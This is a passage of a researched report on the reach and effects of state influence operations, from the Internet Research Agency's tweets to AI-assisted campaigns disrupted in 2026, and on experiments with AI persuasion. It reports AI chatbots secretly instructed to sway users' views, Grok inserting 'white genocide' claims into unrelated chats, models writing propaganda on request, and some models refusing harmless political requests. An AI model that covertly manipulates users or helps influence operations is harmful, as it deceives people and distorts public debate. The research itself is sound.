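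About 64% of these articles used a tweet as a source of opinion, and only about 5% of the tweets contained false information. In August 2016, for example, NPR ran a story about Twitter users' anger at Senator Bernie Sanders for buying a beach house. One of its two examples was @Jenn_Abrams, an American woman the agency had invented. A journalist looking for public reaction needs a short, vivid opinion, which contains no facts to check.

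The figure of 32 outlets out of 33 overstates the agency's reach into the press. The 116 articles amount to about 3.5 a month across all the outlets, and half of the 32 outlets ran only one. Seven appeared on RT, which Russia controls. The New York Times ran one, which quoted an account that was tweeting in Russian about Russia's relations with Turkey. Only 23% of the articles appeared before the 2016 election, and about 5% were about the election. Some 29%, including one about a beagle that plays the piano, were not political.

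A quoted tweet can also reach a large audience without affecting which topics the news covers. Agency tweets appeared in six articles about a comment on healthcare by the winner of the 2017 Miss USA pageant, more than for any other subject. In HuffPost's article, the agency's tweet was the third of ten. The outlets were already covering the pageant and would probably have quoted someone else if the agency had posted nothing.

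The agency may have had more effect on stories about Twitter itself. In 37% of the articles, all the information came from Twitter, and in 12% the agency's account was the only source. The NPR story existed because people seemed angry online, and fake accounts can make such anger look more common than it is. The researchers did not measure how much of the anger behind each story was real, so they can't say how many stories would not have been written without the agency.

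The study probably missed few articles in these 33 outlets, because a search for 20 of the agency's less popular accounts found nothing. But it did not cover smaller outlets, and Twitter later identified about 1,000 more of the agency's accounts.

### Exposure and opinion

Few Americans saw much of the agency's material directly. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines. They estimate that at least 32 million Americans on Twitter could have seen something from Russian accounts in the eight months before the election. But 1% of respondents received 70% of the agency's posts, and 10% received 98%. Self-described strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

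In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained these numbers of posts per day:

| Source | Posts per day |
|---|---|
| National news media | 106 |
| Politicians | 35 |
| The agency | 4 |

The agency therefore supplied about 3% of the posts from these three sources. Even the average of four overstates typical exposure, because the median user received none. Most exposure to foreign accounts came through retweets by people the users followed. By election day, retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of this exposure, so the operation depended on real users to repeat its material.

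Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's posts and changes in people's votes, political polarisation or positions on issues. This is good evidence that the posts did not change many voters' minds directly. It is weaker evidence about heavy exposure, because the most exposed 1% of the sample is only about 15 people. The study also did not measure how important people found each issue.

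Bail and colleagues (2020) surveyed Twitter users in late 2017 and also found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts had much effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. They thought the people who interacted with the accounts may already have been too polarised to change. The study covered one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

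Two other studies found a relationship between the agency's activity and changes in public behaviour, but neither shows that the agency caused them. People tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone after an agency account contacted them, according to *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact by Russia's Internet Research Agency* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020). The agency may have picked people who were already becoming more involved in politics.

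Ruck and colleagues (2019, *First Monday*) used vector autoregression, a method related to the Granger test, to compare opinion polls during 2016 with the number of retweets the agency received. Every 25,000 extra retweets predicted a rise of about one percentage point in Trump's polling a week later. The polls did not predict later retweets, which makes it less likely that Trump's rising popularity drew people to the agency's tweets. beSpacific's *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* reproduces the study's abstract.

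But something else could have driven both the retweets and support for Trump. Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) points out that both jumped around the Republican convention. Ruck and colleagues controlled for the success of Trump's Twitter account but not for news coverage, and they called their test one of "prediction, not causality". They also thought it unlikely that 25,000 retweets alone could move 1% of voters. The Washington Post compared that number with the 75 million tweets about the election, or about one retweet for every 3,000 tweets.

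### Effects through journalists

Eady and colleagues warned against concluding that the campaign had no effect at all, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election*. Comparing people who saw more of the agency's posts with people who saw fewer can miss an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose the agency got a crime story onto national television, and the story raised all viewers' concern about crime by two points on a 100-point scale. Researchers comparing viewers who had seen hundreds of the agency's tweets with viewers who had seen none would find no difference and wrongly conclude that the agency had achieved nothing.

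This objection is correct, but it shows only that such an effect could exist. To affect the public through journalists, the agency would have had to change what they covered, and there is little evidence that it did. In the American experiment with small news outlets, about three extra articles on one subject in one week raised discussion of it for a few days. The agency got about three mentions a month, spread over unrelated subjects, and most were single tweets in stories about something else. It could also have influenced journalists who read its posts but never quoted them. Nobody has measured this, but it remains possible because the agency was often ahead of journalists on the election.

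*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) used a natural experiment to look for indirect effects. The agency's accounts posted about 35% less on Russian holidays that Americans do not celebrate. On those days, betting markets gave the Democrats a better chance of winning the 2016 election. American news doesn't follow the Russian calendar, so this design avoids the main problem with the poll study.

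The result still rests on only about 15 holidays before the election, because Almond and colleagues used seven a year and the betting data began in November 2014. One was 4 November 2016, four days before the vote, when many other things could have moved the odds. Betting odds also measure what traders expect, not what voters think or pay attention to. Most Americans received so few posts from the agency that it is hard to see how a 35% cut could change the odds within a day.

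The method would be more useful for studying the news agenda. Researchers could check whether the subjects the agency promoted received less coverage on Russian holidays and the day after. If coverage didn't fall, the theory that the agency worked through journalists would look much weaker.

The agency may have had its largest effect on the news after journalists and investigators exposed it. Congress held hearings about its accounts, prosecutors charged its staff, and Russian interference stayed in the news for years. Much of that coverage concerned hacking and the Trump campaign's contacts with Russians, so the agency's share of it is unclear.

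### The hacked emails of 2016

Another part of the Russian operation gave journalists real documents. Hackers from Russian military intelligence, which is separate from the Internet Research Agency, stole emails from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released the first batch on 7 October 2016, a month before the election, and more later.

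American news organisations covered the emails widely. They did not have to trust an unknown account, because they could ask the people named in the emails about them. The emails also contained new information about a presidential candidate, and each new batch kept the coverage going by giving journalists something else to report. Unlike the emails, the agency's tweets mostly supplied reactions to existing stories.

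The agency's accounts may have helped prepare for the release. Linvill and Warren found that the trolls, especially those posing as left-wing Americans, began tweeting heavily at noon UTC on 6 October, about 32 hours before WikiLeaks published the emails. They kept this up for at least 14 hours, and a second burst followed the next morning. The timing fits coordination with the leak, but it is weak evidence because the trolls' output varied greatly from day to day. The trolls could also have been preparing for the second presidential debate on 9 October, since Zannettou and colleagues found that the agency's activity peaked just before it.

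Researchers have measured the timing of these tweets precisely, but the effect of the emails on public attention is much harder to isolate. The first batch came out less than an hour after a recording in which Trump boasted about groping women. Clinton's use of a private email server had also been in the news for more than a year, and the FBI announced in late October that it was examining more of her emails. A count of stories about "Clinton" and "emails" would mix the stolen emails with an unrelated scandal. The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson concluded in 2018 that the leaks probably played a significant role in the election's outcome, but this doesn't establish which other subjects lost attention.

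A better test would compare coverage in the hours before and after WikiLeaks released each batch of emails, and check which stories editors dropped to make room. It would still need to account for WikiLeaks choosing when to publish. If the emails did displace other news, it was because they were authentic and concerned someone every newsroom was already covering, advantages the agency could not have gained by writing more tweets.

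## Experiments and simulations with AI-generated persuasion

The Internet Research Agency had to pay people to write its posts, and AI can now do that work. In controlled trials, chatbots have changed opinions more than skilled human persuaders did, and have led people to sign petitions and give money. Researchers have much less evidence on whether AI can change which crisis people care about, because they have mostly chosen the topic themselves and then measured what people thought of it.

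### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

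| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI held to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters, and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

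This advantage depends on people reading long replies. In the first experiment, the researchers paid participants, whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

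### Petitions and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. Across two studies, 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes. Most discussed one of eight real petitions, on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group discussed something non-political. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

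The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. This is what we would expect if the conversation made a cause more salient to its supporters without changing their views. But supporters may have signed for other reasons. For example, some chatbots helped people plan when to act or led them from small commitments to larger ones. These techniques can get someone to sign a petition without holding their attention on the issue afterward.

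The donation results come a little closer to showing crowding out. In the first study, participants could keep a donation with the group behind the petition or switch it to another charity. Those who had discussed the petition were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep it. In the second study, those who had discussed the petition were 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the group behind it over an alternative. One cause therefore gained money that another would have received, although people may have thought just as highly of the other charity as before.

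The contest with professional canvassers ended with a similar test, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### When the topic has to come up

People rarely discuss policy with a chatbot designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

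For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only if the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

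Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

Limited exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The effect on the people reached was therefore about:

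0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. When basic income came up in a covert conversation, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open ones.

The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to discuss foreign crises. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday money and work topics. Participants averaged about 64 conversations each during the eight weeks, so the war would have come up less than once per user on average.

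The experiment was also not designed to put a new issue on anyone's agenda, because the chatbot had to wait for a related subject to come up. A chatbot could instead raise an unrelated issue, as xAI's Grok did in May 2025 when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This brought the topic to people who had not asked about it, but also made the manipulation obvious. Even in the more restrained experiment, participants who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

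After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had encountered a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to every user's news digest and suggested economic topics on the homepage. Over the remaining three weeks, the share rose to 60%. At the earlier pace of about 32 new people a week, it would have risen by only about 7 points. This suggests that a company running a chatbot can influence what its users discuss, though an outside operation would not control the homepage. However, everyone received the changes at about the same time, so there was no comparison group.

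The researchers also checked, after the fact, whether mentions of basic income led people to raise related subjects more often, and found no increase. Users in both groups had about 18 conversations with a suitable opening. The check covered broad subjects that people raise for their own reasons, such as money and work, so it could easily have missed a small rise in interest in basic income itself.

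### Priorities and curiosity

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly exposed people to AI content and then measured how important they found the issue, though one may exist because the field is growing quickly. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, comes closest because participants had to choose between issues.

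Researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Participants made a first budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The researchers had given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative bias without telling participants. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget out of education and 2.7 out of welfare, mostly to veterans and the rest to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot took an average of 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education.

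A chatbot can therefore change how people rank public problems, at least when they ask it for advice and decide immediately afterwards. The model, GPT-3.5, was far weaker than current ones, which may be more persuasive. But a budget is an imperfect measure of salience. Someone may give education more money because the chatbot convinced them that schools are short of it, even if they care about education no more than before. The most-important-problem question similarly confuses an issue's importance with the size of the problem. Because the budget is fixed, any gain for one issue also has to come from another.

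*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) measured interest in an issue separately from opinion. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, a note at the end attributed the article to ChatGPT. The note reduced interest in learning more about the policy by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale, but had no detectable effect on support for it. The note also made the article seem slightly less accurate.

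This is evidence that AI-related cues can affect interest without affecting opinion. It doesn't show that AI-written articles raise or lower interest, since the article was the same with and without the label. A covert operation would not label its own material. If platforms labeled it, readers might become slightly less curious about the crisis it promoted, but such a small effect would be unlikely to change the public agenda.

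Measuring salience directly would take little extra work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned participants to one of two issues, immigration or the minimum wage. In a trial like this, researchers could ask everyone to rate the importance of both issues and of a third that nobody had discussed. If people who talked about immigration rated it higher than the minimum-wage group did, the conversation had raised its salience. If they also rated the undiscussed issue lower than people in a non-political control group did, that would be evidence of crowding out.

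With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, such a trial would reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 points. It would probably find one, at least at first, because about 18 minutes of television over a week made defence seem more important in the New Haven experiment, and a 14-minute conversation is comparable. Researchers would learn more by repeating the ratings a week later, after participants had gone back to their usual news.

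### AI swarms and false signs of concern

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, are more worried about many AI-run accounts working together than about chatbots that talk to one person at a time. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

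Their argument starts from the fact that people learn from one another. If 50 strangers independently mention a problem, that is some evidence that it matters. The posts are no longer evidence of this if one operator controls all 50 accounts, but readers can't tell the difference. Older bots could be identified because they posted similar messages at similar times. An AI swarm could vary its wording and timing, and spread its accounts across communities that have little in common.

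Schroeder and colleagues mainly discuss false agreement, which they call "synthetic consensus". The same method could create false concern. Suppose 20 members of a 1,000-person local forum are posting about border crime, and an operator adds 60 convincing fake members who do the same. The share of members posting about it rises from 2% to 7.5%, and the subject may look like a local preoccupation. Whether this would work in practice depends on several steps, some with much better evidence than others:

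| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI writes varied posts that pass as human | Demonstrated in experiments |
| AI agents coordinate and remember past exchanges | Demonstrated in research systems, but predicted for thousands of accounts on real platforms |
| The accounts escape detection for long periods | Predicted |
| Platforms or journalists mistake fake activity for public interest | Demonstrated with older methods, by Turkey's fake trends and by news stories that quoted Russian trolls |
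| People who see the false concern consider the issue more important | Plausible from experiments with altered rankings, but apparently untested with swarms |

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize". They argue that AI could overcome the cost and slowness that limited the Internet Research Agency. But the agency's larger problem was reach, since most users saw few or none of its posts. Schroeder and colleagues say agents can address this by mapping social networks, finding receptive communities and winning followers there. They do not describe a live campaign in which a swarm has done so.

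Swarms could also become less effective as they spread. Schroeder and colleagues expect users and ranking algorithms to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame if AI posts fill people's feeds. Attention would then move towards politicians, celebrities and large brands, and perhaps professional newsrooms. An operation would gain less from inventing ordinary citizens and more from a real politician repeating its topic. The change could still help an operation that wanted to bury a crisis, because posts by ordinary witnesses would become harder to find.

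Safety training in commercial models may make the posts harder to produce. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with claims from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. They asked each model to write social media content supporting a claim, then measured how often it avoided passing the harmful claim on. The rate ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some high-scoring models also tended to refuse harmless political requests.

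These scores are weak evidence of how well safety training would stop an operation, because an operation needs only one compliant model. The benchmark also leaves out claims that its fact-checker rated as true. That is reasonable for a test of harmful claims, but an operation can change which issues people notice by choosing true stories, as the Internet Research Agency's fake local news feeds did. A model may help with this by summarising hundreds of real crimes, for example, even if it refuses to make up false ones.

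### Simulated campaigns

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm on a real platform, so some have built artificial platforms. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network with 10,000 AI-generated users, called civilians. The researchers then added 1,000 AI operators and a manager that guided them through a campaign. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with a matching one that had no operators.

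One campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects. It raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 10, relative to the runs without operators. Another campaign tried to reduce trust in public institutions and lowered it by 0.336 points.

These changes follow from rules that the researchers wrote. When a civilian encounters a post, another AI model judges its content, and the program calculates:

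change in view = persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

Suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, its source has a trust score of 0.4, the update rate is 0.1 and the judge's confidence is 0.8. With the other terms set to 1, the civilian's view moves by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.016 points. These values are invented, but they show that the simulation can't be used to test whether such posts persuade people, because that effect is built into the formula.

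The simulation is even less able to show what happens to human attention. Its formula does not lower concern about one issue when concern about another rises, so it does not represent a finite pool of worry. The program also decides which posts a civilian encounters, whereas a real person can skim posts, get bored or log off. The operators also made up a large share of the accounts, with one for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with them.

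Olejnik and colleagues did record something close to salience, the share of civilians' posts that concerned each campaign's topic. By the end, 42.6% of the posts they measured were about public institutions, 2.9% about Russia and 1.0% about eating insects. They did not measure these shares in the runs without operators, so it is unclear how much the campaigns added. Still, Russia came up almost three times as often as insects although views on the two had moved by the same amount, so even in this simulation the change in opinion was a poor guide to how much civilians discussed a topic.

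Simulated people can also react more strongly than real ones. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) compared human and AI-simulated readers' responses to partisan headlines that an AI had rewritten. The simulated readers saw much larger improvements in how unbiased and comprehensive the headlines were, but their responses on trustworthiness and openness to the article's perspective were similar to those of humans. Researchers therefore need human data to find out which outcomes a simulation predicts accurately and which it gets badly wrong.

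Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion, and present the system as a tool for research and for testing defences. Researchers could also use it to test their methods for studying real campaigns. The program records which posts each simulated user encountered and what changed afterwards. Researchers could apply a Granger test or a Hawkes model to the posts alone, then check the results against this record to see whether the method correctly identified the accounts that had started a discussion. If a method failed even with complete data, there would be little reason to trust its estimates of what a real operation achieved.

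## AI-assisted influence operations recorded from 2023 to 2026

Outsiders studying real operations rely on scraped websites, public view counts and reports from the companies whose tools the operators used, whereas a simulation can record everything each user saw. These sources are much better for measuring how much an operation produced than how many real people noticed it. By late 2026, the evidence suggested that AI had helped operations publish more, and a few of them had got material into real news outlets. There was almost no evidence of whether any crisis had become more or less important to the public.

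### Output before and after AI

The clearest evidence on how these operations produce content comes from DC Weekly, a website that a Russian operation ran as a fake American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mainly from the Russian state outlet RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American opinion site. They then switched to using an AI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the wording stopped matching the sources, and because an article from the first day of AI use contained a stray note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

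Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months before the switch as the baseline, because output had dropped in the final two months and comparing with those would have made the increase look even larger. They can't rule out that something else in the operation, such as staffing, changed at the same time.

The extra articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims, by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. As in most persuasion trials, though, participants had to read the articles, so the experiment did not test whether people would choose to read them.

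The change in topics matters more for public attention. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it was spread across them:

entropy = −Σ (share of topic × log of that share)

An article about a single topic scores 0, and one split equally between two topics scores about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers interpret as the site covering a wider range of topics. But they averaged the scores of individual articles, so the result shows only that articles mixed more topics on average. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0 even though it covered 28 topics.

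A second test is more informative. The researchers had a language model score how strongly each article related to four subjects, from 0 to 1:

| Subject | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October probably explains part of the rise in international news. Coverage of guns and crime rose even after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The pattern resembles the Internet Research Agency's preference for crime stories, but Wack and colleagues can't say whether the operators intended it or it came with the new sources. The operators also used a language model to help select stories. Stray notes show that it scored candidate stories for importance, giving a 75 to a Fox News story about alleged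 abuses at the US tax agency.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine other operations for Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. They found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production but that quality was low. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left its AI prompts in the headlines. Falsos Amigos, very likely run from China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to republish articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN under other names, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

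This is consistent with the survey result. Wack and colleagues tested news articles, which language models already wrote well in 2023, while much of what Graphika reviewed was synthetic video, cartoons and celebrity voices, where flaws were easier to notice. Video models have improved since, so Graphika's finding about quality will probably go out of date sooner than the rest of its review.

### Views without comments

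Most of the nine operations attracted little or no attention from real users. The pro-Russian campaigns Operation Overload and Operation Undercut got most of their engagement from their own accounts or from existing supporters. CyberScoop reported a similar result for an earlier phase of Doppelgänger, the network of imitation news sites linked to the Social Design Agency. An analyst saw "at most" a handful of views for each post promoting its articles.

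Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, posted more than 4,500 videos with AI-generated voices. It gained 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still conclude that it failed to gain real engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

However, comments are a poor measure of exposure, because somebody can watch ten minutes of video about China overtaking the United States without writing anything. The New Haven viewers' priorities changed in 1980 even though they had nowhere to comment. Shadow Play reached a large audience that didn't respond if most of its 120 million views came from people, but it may have reached almost nobody if the operators bought the views. YouTube could tell which happened, but outsiders can't tell from the public view counts.

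Assessments of CopyCop conflict in a similar way. Its posts received minimal engagement, yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that it had very high visibility. Both can be true if a few stories spread widely and nearly all the others failed. DC Weekly published one such story, a false report that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress.

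The AI-written articles probably helped only indirectly. Wack and colleagues think they mainly made DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that visitors would trust the few stories the operation had carefully invented. Articles used this way don't need readers of their own. But the yacht story, like the Social Design Agency's hostile comments about aid, kept Americans talking about Ukraine.

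### A think tank with borrowed experts

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts very likely based in Russia. Its report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes how the operators used them to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed research organisation in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, including one on migration that appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science.

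Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name. It also found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

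AI played a limited part. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the website. A Slavic speaker seems to have drafted some of them and then machine-translated them. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for a traffic light.

Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had made logos for a dozen channels. If all of them were that size, they would have had 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, counting people once for each channel they followed. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which uses categories 1 to 6 to rate how far operations spread. This rating means the operation had produced its content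 and gained modest exposure, with only slight signs of pick-up.

The institute's writing resembled an attempt to shift attention. In its report on Germany, it told readers that the country needed an industrial policy, an "honest discussion about identity" and politicians loyal to the German people. The Social Design Agency had similarly wanted Americans to turn to domestic problems. But OpenAI did not report any evidence that Germans became more interested in industrial policy, and an audience this small was unlikely to make a visible difference.

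### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October got further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark's operators worked from Russia and targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected at least some of the resulting false claims.

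In their most successful hoax, by their own account, they posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, in May 2026 and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, and a Polish outlet also covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

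OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. According to NPR, the rating rested on a political figure's public response. It is therefore a weaker indication of audience size than it seems, because one politician's reaction can raise an operation's category even if few people hear about it.

The operators also ran a research centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that they paid real researchers, who published more than 60 articles without knowing that they worked for people in Russia. Much of this was original research about relations between India and Latin America, which seems unrelated to the aim of damaging Ukraine. The operators may have been building the centre's reputation for later use.

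Bogus Bylines, which operated from Iran, relied on AI more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. NPR cites a count of at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor, a British site, under four of the false names. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though only a fraction of them would have seen any given article.

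The same operators generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The operators, models and main subject were the same for both, but the articles went further because editors gave them access to readers.

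Even so, nearly 100 articles from July 2025 to October 2026 is a small number, about 1.5 a week across all the outlets. In the American experiment with small news outlets, about three extra articles in one week increased discussion of a subject, but the researchers had chosen quiet weeks, whereas the Iran war was one of the biggest stories in the world. The Media and Journalism Research Center's sample of mostly Western outlets carried more articles about Gaza in an average two days than Bogus Bylines placed in 15 months.

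The operation also followed public attention rather than leading it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation's articles became more frequent after the war broke out. The war probably increased both the operation's output and public interest in Iran.

| Operation | Production | Exposure | Pick-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly | Daily output rose 2.4 times | Unknown for the site | Tens of thousands of users and members of Congress repeated one false story |
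| Shadow Play | More than 4,500 videos | 120 million views, an unknown share of them real | Little sign of any |
| Burke Institute | Copied articles, AI-written posts | Few views per post, Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Slight |
| Dark Clark | Faked documents, more than 60 research articles | Unknown | Peruvian and Polish outlets, a politician, official denials |
| Bogus Bylines | Nearly 100 articles, batches of comments | Unknown for the articles, low for the comments | About a dozen outlets |

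The table omits the fourth step, importance, because the evidence goes no further than the third. Dark Clark comes closest to having affected attention to a crisis, and if it did, it probably made some people in Peru and Poland think about Ukraine more. Its operators wanted to lower those people's opinion of Ukraine.

### Generated footage in the Iran war

Many people with no connection to influence operations also make AI-generated images of wars. In March 2026, Channels TV carried an AFP report on AI-made videos of captured American soldiers, burning US embassies and an Israeli city in ruins. Researchers told AFP that there was far more of this material than in any earlier conflict.

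The AFP report doesn't give these videos' share of all views of posts about the war, which would help show how much of the discussion they took up. That share could be small even if the videos were widely watched. With hypothetical figures, 200 million views would be 2% of a total of 10 billion. AI Forensics, a European non-profit cited by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, found that 25% of top TikTok search results contained AI-generated imagery, and that automated accounts had posted more than 80% of that material. But the 25% figure measures search results rather than what people watched, and it isn't specific to any crisis.

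Even if generated videos made up a large share of posts about Iran, that would not show that they had drawn attention from other crises. A fake video of Tel Aviv in ruins competes most directly with real footage of the same war. It might also make the war look more dramatic and keep people watching for longer, leaving less attention for Ukraine or Sudan. The Bluesky study found that users' attention shifted sharply to Iran when the war began, but it did not separate real footage from fake.

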